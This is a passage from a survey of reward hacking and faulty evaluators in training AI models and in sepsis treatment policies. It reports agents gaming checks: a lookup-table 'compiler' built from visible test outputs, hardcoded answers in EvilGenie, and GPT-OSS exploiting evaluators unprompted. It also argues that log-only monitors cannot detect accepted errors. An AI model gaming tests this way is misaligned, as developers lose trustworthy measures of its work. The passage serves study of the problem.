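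Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without RLVR and attribute the behaviour to RLVR. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which weakens the comparison. One open model, OLMo-3 32B, took no shortcuts although its developers had used RLVR. Its successor, which had more RLVR training, took 13 shortcuts.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward for matching the labels under the original names, and the other for matching them after renaming. In the first run, the reward under the original names began to diverge from the reward after renaming at about step 250, and the gap reached roughly 3.5 points out of a possible 10 by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. With one run per condition, the size of the gap is uncertain,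 but the runs differed only in the check that supplied the reward.

The labels in these tasks were visible because inferring a rule requires examples. If the evaluator tested each answer on other trains with hidden labels, a list of the visible trains would fail, but a wrong rule could still pass. For example, if every train with a red car in the hidden set also had a short car, the evaluator would accept "a train goes east if it has a short car".

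The scoring formula also affects how well a memorized list scores. Suppose a policy sees the labels of 800 compounds and must write a rule that the evaluator checks on another 200. A rule that only lists the active compounds among the 800 classifies all 200 test compounds as inactive, so it scores the same as a rule that always answers "inactive".

### How training can favour accepted errors

Moya and colleagues explain when training turns occasional accepted errors into the policy's main strategy. As before, *p* is the acceptance rate and *q* is the share of accepted outputs that are errors. If *p*′ and *q*′ are the rates at which they change during training, the probability of a correct output, *p*(1 − *q*), changes at the rate

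(1 − *q*)*p*′ − *pq*′

and it falls whenever *pq*′ > (1 − *q*)*p*′, even though the reward is still rising.

Whether *q* grows depends on how the updates affect three groups of outputs: correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, that is, the direction in which the weights must move to raise it fastest. The share of errors grows exactly when

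(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*|*s*_H − *s*_G|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, correct answers might be longer than rejected answers, and accepted errors longer still. A policy that learns to write longer answers will then move past the correct answers towards the accepted errors.

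The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It reflects how training reinforces what the policy already produces. When errors make up more of the accepted outputs, they receive more of the reinforcement, which can raise their share further.

In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three possible answers, one from each group, and has a separate adjustable number for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the error gains on the correct answer whenever *q* is above one half. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 20% and the error with 40%. Following the exact gradient of the reward gives these probabilities:

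| Stage | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Correctness at its highest | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| Acceptance reaches 99% | 11% | 88% | 1% |

At first, both accepted answers gain probability as the rejected one loses it. Once the rejected answer has little probability left, the wrong accepted answer gains probability from the correct one. If the two accepted answers had started with each other's probabilities, the same process would have favoured the correct one.

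Moya and colleagues also simulated a larger choice problem in which the evaluator initially accepted two thirds of the outputs. When errors initially made up 10% of the accepted outputs, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. Errors that began as a minority could therefore take over, because leakage held them back less than in the three-answer case.

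### Why training logs cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect accepted errors from the training logs, even if the logs contain every prompt, output, reward, weight and gradient.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same evaluator, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some accepted outputs are errors. Both training runs start from the same weights and use the same random choices, so the policy produces the same first output. The evaluator gives that output the same reward in both worlds because the reward depends on the output and the record, not on whether the output is correct. The update is therefore the same, and so is the next output. By induction, the two logs are identical.

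If runs with and without accepted errors produce the same logs, a monitor that reads only the logs must behave the same way in both cases. If it raises an alarm in 80% of runs with accepted errors, it also raises a false alarm in 80% of runs without any. Knowing that errors exist doesn't help locate them, because the logs can be the same even when different accepted outputs are wrong.

For the same reason, no method that uses only the logs is guaranteed to fix the problem. Suppose the evaluator accepts two kinds of output, A and B, only one of which is correct. Making A rarer removes errors if A is wrong, but removes correct answers if B is wrong. Methods that keep the policy close to its starting point, or favour gentler changes in the reward, have the same limitation. They may help in a particular case, but the developer can't tell from the logs whether they have.

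The result assumes that the monitor knows nothing about the task beyond the evaluator's verdicts. A programmer who reads an accepted program and spots a bug is using other knowledge. Helff and colleagues also use other knowledge when they rename the trains, since they know that a train's name doesn't affect where it goes.

Suppose some of the assay's false signals come from chemicals that glow. If a policy learned to call these chemicals active, its training log would look the same as if they really were active. To tell the difference, chemists would have to test the chemicals with a second assay that does not rely on light, because repeating the first would reproduce the false signal.

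### Correcting the training with audits

In Moya and colleagues' method, an audit reveals whether an accepted output is correct. The method uses audits to change the direction of training as well as to count errors.

1. The policy produces a batch of outputs, and the evaluator scores them.
2. An auditor checks a random fraction of the accepted outputs.
3. The training program estimates the direction in which the weights would have to move to make accepted errors more likely. If it audits a quarter of the accepted outputs, it counts each error it finds four times, so that the estimate is right on average.
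4. It removes the part of this direction that would change the acceptance rate, and moves the weights the opposite way.

Step 4 protects the correct outputs. Accepted outputs are either correct or errors, so if the correction leaves total acceptance unchanged and makes errors less likely, it must make correct outputs more likely. Without this step, the correction could suppress correct outputs along with errors, since both depend on the same weights.

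Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives six digits and a table of replacements, and the model must replace each digit with two others to form a 12-digit answer. The evaluator checks only the last two digits. The prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the evaluator accepts a copy of the hint even though it is wrong. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of examples, some of which copied the hint, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. The results in the table are averages over five runs on test prompts.

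| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted output audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted outputs audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

A developer watching only the reward of the GRPO run would have seen an almost perfect result. The quarter-audit version audited about 72 of 320 outputs per run. A simpler correction without step 4 did about as well by the end, with 96.1% correct at the same audit rate. Removing the acceptance component helped the model improve sooner, at least when the auditor checked every accepted output. After five rounds, that version was right on 85.0% of a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler correction.

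The experiment was designed to produce this failure. Copying was already more common than solving the problem when GRPO began, and one trick worked on every prompt. Having a single trick probably also made the audits unusually effective, because catching a few copied answers was enough to discourage copying on every prompt. If each task had its own kind of error, the same number of audits might teach the policy much less.

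The experiment does not meet all the assumptions of the theorem behind the correction. The theorem assumes that updates are exact and continuous, that the evaluator never changes and never rejects a correct output, and that audits are accurate and cover every kind of error the policy produces. For a scientific task, each audit may also require another laboratory experiment.

### Held-out tests as a check on software

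Developers often keep some tests back and treat a pass on them as evidence that a program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines how far programs that pass visible tests fall short on hidden ones. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a program, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would.

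Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests with nearly every model, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for weaker models and for bigger programs. The gap that one run in ten exceeded (the 90th percentile) rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though the abstract gives 28. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

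In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program that managed the agent discarded that version because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

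Agents more often failed without using a trick. For example, one agent built a database whose commands for selecting, joining and grouping data each worked alone but could not pass information to one another. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Keeping the visible tests secret would have stopped the lookup table, because the agent needed the test programs to compute their outputs. The database would still have passed, because its commands satisfied single-feature tests whether or not the agent had read them. The hidden tests exposed the database because they combined features. It would have passed a hidden suite of single-feature tests.

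Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails will show the same gap as one that exploits the tests. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. When they added combined features to the visible tests, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. Better tests helped when the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to, not when it lacked the ability. The hidden tests are also finite, so a program that passes them all may still contain errors.

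Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared held-out tests with other ways of catching bad solutions. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, put most of the tests in a file the agent could read and edit, and held back up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, no solution that hardcoded the visible answers passed all the held-out tests. But three solutions by Anthropic's Claude Code passed them without solving the problem in general. They used rough rules that happened to fit the tests, as a program might return 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Four legitimate solutions each failed one held-out test.

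Language models that read the code did better, and the two best judges made no mistakes on the clear problems. However, the dataset contained only 12 true cases. People mainly reviewed solutions that some method had already flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would not appear in the count.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 clear ones. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. On some of the nine, the expected answer was arbitrary, so a genuine solution had almost no chance of passing. If developers hid all the tests, the agents could no longer copy the expected answers, but the reward would still penalise genuine solutions.

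### When weak tests do little damage

None of the studies of held-out tests above used the test results to train a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) did, using test suites whose gaps nobody had planted. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before collecting the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and its extended version, MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and a second group with only the added tests. Both groups used the same 250 problems and 400 steps of GRPO.

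The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the more thorough tests. On 292 other problems, all scored with the more thorough tests, the models trained on the added tests were only 0.20 points better than those trained on the original tests. With 95% confidence, the true difference was below 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests did not grow significantly during training.

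Zhang examined all 2,821 of those programs and confirmed bugs in 48%. In many of the other cases, the added tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem did not allow. A larger hidden record can therefore introduce new errors that penalize correct programs.

The models could already write most of the wrong programs before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded how often a program passed the original tests but failed the added ones. This rate predicted well where training would reward failing programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Developers can run such a check with little compute, and can also look for errors the evaluator accepts by feeding it many altered outputs (fuzzing).

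In two other small models, the errors occurred in similar places, and 800 steps of training did not detectably increase them, though the test could have missed a modest increase in one of the two. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find strategies that these could not.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking using about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable evaluator. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the evaluators very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were real attempts at the problem, with bugs that the limited tests had missed.

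Some models use exploits unprompted far more often than others. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Failing to produce hacking in one model family is therefore weak evidence that another won't hack.

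These results seem to conflict with the collapse that Moya and colleagues observed. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty evaluators and conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards.

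The damage can be far greater when the policy can trigger an error at will. Gupta and Joshi also describe a controlled study in which an evaluator accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", 0.6% of answers were correct after training, compared with 85.6% with an accurate evaluator. When the feature triggered a false acceptance only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much the feature improved the reward and how often the policy used it at the start.

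Zhang's errors were hard to exploit in this way. In the problem where the models most persistently earned reward for bugs, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs, and a bug that passed one problem's tests was of little use on others. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, copying the hint worked on every prompt.

What the policy can learn from assay errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. If a laboratory mislabels 5% of compounds at random, the policy can't predict which ones from their descriptions, so it can gain reward from the errors only by memorising them. If the same number of false results all come from chemicals that glow, the policy can learn to recognise those chemicals and predict the false result, and it will do the same for new compounds that glow.

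### Correct answers by invalid methods

An answer can be true and match the record without showing the ability the designers wanted. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this in mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that evaluators usually score by the final answer. They count a correct solution as a hack if an essential step relies on guessing, incomplete search or a formula recalled without derivation instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. They don't count a valid method as a hack just because it differs from the official one.

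Such solutions made up 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on problems at the level of international olympiads, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Across the models tested, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that received credit were hacks by this definition.

Whether a correct answer counts as a hack can depend on what the problem is for. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until the product matched. The match proves that the answer is right, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Ren and colleagues still classify this as a hack because the search replaced the derivation they expected. The answer is good enough for a user who only wants the six primes, but not for a developer who uses the problem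 to train or measure number-theoretic reasoning, because the method would fail if the primes were far apart.

The rates come from an automatic judge. On solutions that experts had labelled, it agreed with them about 75% of the time and found 61% of the hacks. Because it misses hacks, Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds. However, the same figures imply that experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged to be legitimate. Missed hacks and false alarms nearly cancelled out in the labelled set, but they may not do so elsewhere.

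Ren and colleagues also tried telling a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model abstained on 27.3% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and properly derived also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Slightly more than half of the lost accuracy came from a drop in correct answers reached by shortcuts, and the rest came from a drop in properly derived ones.

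## Planning from logs that record only the actions taken

Choices are harder to score than predictions when the log records only the actions taken. One assay result is enough to check a prediction of "active" or "inactive", but a hospital's files show only what followed the treatment each patient received. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for scoring choices missing from the log, and a policy can exploit that rule even if the log is accurate and hidden from the policy.

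### Three rules for a missing result

Suppose again that the laboratory has tested only 600 of the 1,000 compounds, but that the 1,000 now belong to two chemical families. The familiar family has 590 compounds, of which 59 are active, and the unusual family has 410, of which 41 are active, so 10% of each family is active. The chemists tested every compound in the familiar family. In the unusual family they tested only the ten that looked most promising, and four of those were active.

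The policy names a compound and receives a reward of 1 if the compound is active. The table shows the average reward for picking a compound at random within each family, under different rules for untested compounds.

| Rule for an untested compound | Familiar family | Unusual family |
|---|---|---|
| Give a reward of 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Exclude it from the average | 10% | 40% |
| Fill in the average of the family's tested compounds | 10% | 40% |
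| Fill in the average of all tested compounds | 10% | 11% |

Giving untested compounds a reward of 0 steers the policy towards the kinds of compound already tested. Excluding them from the average steers it towards the unusual family because of results from ten hand-picked compounds. Exclusion also lets a policy protect its average by naming an untested compound whenever it is uncertain, because those choices don't count towards it.

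Imputation, or filling in the missing results, encourages the policy to look for compounds that the filling rule overrates. The overall average is close to the truth here only because the two families happen to be equally good. A learned model could make finer guesses, but the policy could exploit its errors too.

Excluding incomplete records causes similar trouble in medicine. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) examines sepsis records in which some patients' data end early because the hospital discharged them. These patients are probably healthier than average, so excluding them can make a treatment look worse than it is. The paper compares exclusion with inverse-probability weighting, which gives a complete record more weight when similar records are often incomplete. If a quarter of similar patients have complete records, each complete record counts four times.

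### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would perform from records produced by another. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the most common approach, importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. The weight of patient *n* is

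*w*ₙ = ∏ₜ π_new(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_log(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the information about the patient at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the treatment the patient received, and π_log is the doctors' policy. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of *w*ₙ*R*ₙ over all patients, where *R*ₙ is the patient's total reward.

If doctors give a drug to 20% of similar patients and the new policy would give it to 60%, each patient who received it counts three times. This is right on average because the doctors' probability cancels:

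Σ_a π_log(*a* | *s*) × [π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_log(*a* | *s*)] × *R*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_a π_new(*a* | *s*) *R*(*s*, *a*)

The cancellation requires coverage, which means that any treatment the new policy might choose for a patient must be one that doctors sometimes chose for patients in the same condition. This is necessary because no weight can make up for a treatment that appears in no record.

The estimate also assumes that *s* includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome (no hidden confounding). For example, if doctors mostly reserve a treatment for severe cases and *s* omits severity, the treatment can look harmful even if it helps all patients.

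| Patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Share the doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild cases | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 severe cases | 50% | 40% | 90% |

If the log records severity, importance sampling correctly estimates 72.5% survival for treating everyone and 65% for treating nobody. If the log omits severity, the estimates are 54.5% and 85%, and the policy learns to withhold a treatment that helps. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that the log contains every confounder, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge.

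Rare actions make the estimate noisy. If doctors chose a treatment for 2% of patients and the new policy always chooses it, each of those patients has a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0. With 1,000 patients and a true success rate of 70%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 had received the treatment. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, reduces the standard deviation from 19 to about 10 points but can introduce bias.

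The problem is worse for long treatments because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If a policy with fixed recommendations matches the doctors' choices half the time at each of 13 decisions, it matches all of them for only one patient in 8,192. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) limited each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰.

### Why rare plans look best

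A policy that searches a log for the best results will also find the luckiest ones. Suppose the log contains 50 rare plans, each tried ten times and each with a true success rate of 70%. A given plan succeeds all ten times with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The probability that at least one of the 50 has a perfect record is

1 − (1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.76

Suppose a common plan succeeded in 800 of 1,000 attempts and has a true success rate of 80%. A rare plan beats that record if it succeeds in nine of ten attempts, and the probability that at least one of the 50 does this is more than 99.9%. A policy that chooses the plan with the best record will almost always pick a worse plan. More data on the common plan wouldn't help, because the error comes from the rare ones.

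*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a similar criticism of reinforcement learning for sepsis. The usual treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards because many of these patients die, while rarer treatments can have high but noisy estimated values. A policy that maximises estimated value may then recommend a dangerous treatment.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used hospital records to train a policy to choose these doses.

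Komorowski and colleagues divided each patient's care into four-hour steps and grouped the measurements into 750 states. At each step, the policy chose one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors, 25 combinations in all. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They used the records of one Boston hospital to estimate how patients moved between states after each action, then calculated the best policy under these estimates. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

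They built 500 such models from different groupings of the patients, and kept the policy whose estimated value on held-back patients had the highest lower confidence bound. They evaluated this policy with weighted importance sampling on 79,073 admissions to other intensive care units. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

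An estimate of 84.5 implies that roughly 8% of patients or fewer would die, while 16.4% died in hospital. Halving mortality by changing two doses would be extraordinary, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

### The objections

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician, published a warning about such estimates five months before the AI Clinician appeared. They trained a similar policy on the same Boston database and found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate depended on a few unusually short stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

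Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more patients in their estimate by having the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and divide the other 1% among the remaining actions. This helps less than it seems to. When a doctor takes an action that doctors choose half the time, the patient's weight roughly doubles if the policy recommends that action, but is multiplied by less than 0.001 if it recommends another.

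In one of Gottesman and colleagues' estimates, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors. Importance sampling evaluates this policy only on patients who received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. The researchers' trained policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Many of these patients had died after aggressive treatment and very few had gone without it, so the algorithm had little evidence that minimal treatment would be worse.

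The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave any. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that recommends small doses will seem to do best when doctors' doses match it.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that giving no drugs had also scored above the doctors in most of Komorowski and colleagues' 500 models. They built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. In one example, their model recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

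Jeter and colleagues argue that a policy can "game the system" by disagreeing with doctors on difficult cases. If the patient dies, the death counts against the doctors but hardly at all against a policy that would have done something else. The evaluation does have this weakness, but the AI Clinician did not learn its recommendations from importance weights. Komorowski and colleagues used the weights to choose among the 500 candidates, so any gaming would have come from that selection.

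Jeter and colleagues also object to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can fall and then recover after a vasopressor, so the average may suggest that doctors gave the drug to a patient whose pressure was normal. A later simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that fixed steps can produce policies that adapt poorly to irregular timing. Retrospective evaluation cannot detect this if the test data use the same steps. The AI Clinician's data also included some laboratory values at times when doctors would not yet have had them.

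### The reply

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agree that the score for giving no drugs comes from the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They point out that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only a small fraction of the original data, so that model's failures don't show what the original would do.

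In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions. But 5% is low coverage for a single step and far too low for a sequence of 13, and in the other 237 states doctors had chosen the recommended action 5% of the time or less. Recommending more drugs rules out one kind of biased comparison, but it doesn't show that the patients who received the recommended doses were otherwise similar to the rest.

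The reply is stronger on the choice of reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the policy to earn some reward for maintaining blood pressure, which would teach it more directly what vasopressors do. Komorowski and colleagues answer that treatments can improve short-term measures such as blood pressure and still reduce long-term survival. A reward for blood pressure could therefore teach the policy to improve blood pressure in ways that make patients less likely to survive.

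They also say that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use, and would need prospective testing. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), members of the same team began a safety assessment by defining four clinical hazards. Checking a policy for specific dangerous recommendations doesn't require estimating how many lives it would save.

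*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) does not use off-policy evaluation for sepsis, partly because the method can assign a very high value to an obviously bad policy. The paper also notes that nobody knows the probabilities in the doctors' policy, which importance sampling needs to compute every weight.

### Staying close to what doctors did

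Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting a policy to decisions that doctors made often enough to evaluate, and keeping it similar to their usual practice. They also suggest policies that give several treatments some probability, because more patients will then have received a treatment the policy could choose. With these limits, researchers can find the best of existing practice but cannot discover a good treatment that nobody tried.

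In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a language model. They train the model only to imitate doctors, so the outcomes never change its weights. At each step, the language model samples several of the 25 dose combinations. A separate numerical model, trained on the outcomes, then picks the one with the highest estimated value, preferring combinations on which its two internal estimates agree.

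The number of samples limits how far the policy can move from imitation. If the language model gives an action a probability of 1% and samples eight candidates, that action appears among them at most 8% of the time, so the final policy cannot choose it more often than that. On held-out patients, the policy's estimated value exceeded the doctors' by 0.214, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

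This estimate is still retrospective and doesn't show that the policy would save lives. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from a language model that imitates doctors doesn't guarantee coverage for every selected action, because the model can give some probability to a treatment that no doctor chose for a comparable patient. But their selection method required fewer limits on extreme weights than simply maximising estimated value did.

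### Pessimistic estimates

Designers can also judge each plan by a cautious estimate, such as a lower bound on its success rate, instead of its average result. A plan that succeeded in all ten of its attempts has a one-sided 95% lower bound of 74%. The common plan, which succeeded in 800 of 1,000 attempts, has a lower bound of about 78%, so a pessimistic policy chooses the common plan.

The lower bound of 74% is still above the rare plan's true rate of 70%, because the policy picked the luckiest of 50 plans. Correcting for 50 comparisons lowers the bound to about 50%. The AI Clinician's developers also used a lower bound, but such a bound accounts only for chance, not for hidden differences between patients.

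Conservative Q-learning builds pessimism into training by lowering the estimated value of actions that seldom appear in the log. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used it for another class of sepsis drugs. Pessimism penalises rare plans that are good as well as those that were only lucky. A plan that works 95% of the time would get the same bound after ten successes as the plan that works 70% of the time, and a policy that never chose it would produce no further evidence about it.

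### Prospective trials

To find out what an untried choice would do, somebody has to try it. A laboratory could test some of the 400 missing compounds, but for patients, researchers need a trial, which takes far more time and exposes people to risk.

Research on vasopressin, which doctors often add when another vasopressor isn't enough, shows why a trial may be necessary. The reinforcement learning study OVISS favoured adding it when the dose of the other drug reached about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. Doctors had typically waited until 0.37. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the mortality benefit in OVISS was larger than expected. Earlier randomised trials of this type of drug gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).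 However, the guide notes that starting at the right time might matter more than those trials could show.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial, VASSPR, that is comparing an earlier and a later start of vasopressin in 13 hospitals. Each hospital switches between the two strategies over time, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. VASSPR tests fixed thresholds rather than the OVISS policy, but it can show whether the earlier start that OVISS favoured reduces deaths. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review, finds that many AI systems perform well during development but substantially fewer have undergone external validation or prospective use.

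### Environments with solved dynamics

No results are missing if the evaluator can calculate what every action would have done. Shen and colleagues make this possible in the planning environments described earlier. After their program solves a planning problem, a language model turns the problem into a scenario with tools. The same equations determine what happens after each action and how the evaluator scores the result.

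In a shop, for example, stock ordered early takes up storage space later, and no later order can recover a lost sale. The program can compute these consequences for any sequence of orders, including one that no previous policy used. Since the program can run a rare plan itself, the plan can't look good merely because it happened to turn out well in ten old records.

Shen and colleagues produced 3,300 environments for a few cents each. After training on three families of problems, their model also improved on eight families it had not seen. In a separate simulation of running an online shop for a year, it finished with 3.4 times as much money as it did before training.

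The method works only where somebody can write down the dynamics, and nobody can do that exactly for a patient with sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues also trained their policy in a simulation, but they estimated the simulation from the hospital's log, so it had the same gaps as the log. A policy trained on invented equations may do very well in simulation and still fail where the real dynamics differ.

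### Warning signs in the log

If exploiting a reward requires unusual actions, poor coverage might itself be a warning. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of this idea. A language model with half a billion parameters played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with 156 possible words. The true goal was to solve the puzzle in as few turns as possible, but the flawed reward gave more credit for correct letters in the wrong place than for letters in the right place.

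Seven attempts to produce reward hacking with GRPO failed, so the experimenter trained policies on examples from a scripted player that exploited the reward. One resulting policy solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for the starting model. But it took so many turns that its score on the true goal fell from 0.245 to 0.207, a drop that a developer tracking only the solve rate would have missed.

The experimenter then tried to evaluate several policies using 2,000 games played by an honest policy, which chose random words 15% of the time to improve coverage. The effective sample size is the share of those games that still count after weighting. The last column gives the share of a policy's actions that the honest policy would take almost only through random exploration.

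| Policy | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed, still honest | 0.64 | 5% |
| Much better at the true goal | 0.03 | 1% |
| Worse on both reward and goal | 0.12 | 12% |
| Three hacked policies | 0.00 | 15–16% |

All three hacked policies had almost no coverage, but so did the policy that had greatly improved. The share of unfamiliar actions separated the groups better, but this check could miss a policy that exploited the reward with familiar words and flag an honest policy with unusual preferences. When the experimenter compared a hacked policy with an honest one that was about equally far from the log, none of six statistics met the preregistered test for detecting hacking specifically.

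The study also made a lucky selection itself. An earlier policy seemed to qualify as hacked because its score on the true goal had fallen by 0.051, but the changes in two repeats were −0.002 and +0.002, and the experimenter withdrew the result. The remaining evidence comes from one small model, one flawed reward and a single random seed per evaluation, so the pattern of unfamiliar actions may not hold in other settings.

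Where coverage was adequate, the estimates were within about 0.015 of the policies' actual rewards. But the reward being estimated was flawed, so a policy that hacked it and had good coverage would have received an accurate, high estimate.

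## Scientific rewards from computed substitutes

In the choice version of the compound example, the evaluator can score every choice because chemists have tested all 1,000 compounds. If a policy designs new molecules instead, the evaluator has no recorded results for them because nobody has made them yet. The same is true of a new crystal, a new way to train a language model or a plan for a medical study. A hospital's log has gaps, but a truly new proposal may have no comparable results.

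To train a policy on such tasks, developers compute the reward from a substitute, which can be a physical simulation, a predictor built from earlier measurements, or a language model that grades proposals against a private list of requirements.

Designers can hide the substitute from the policy as they would a record. However, the substitute, not a measurement, now determines the maximum reward, which is the highest score it gives to any proposal, even if that score is an error. Unlike random errors in an assay, a substitute's errors depend on the proposal, so the policy can learn which proposals produce them without seeing the formula.

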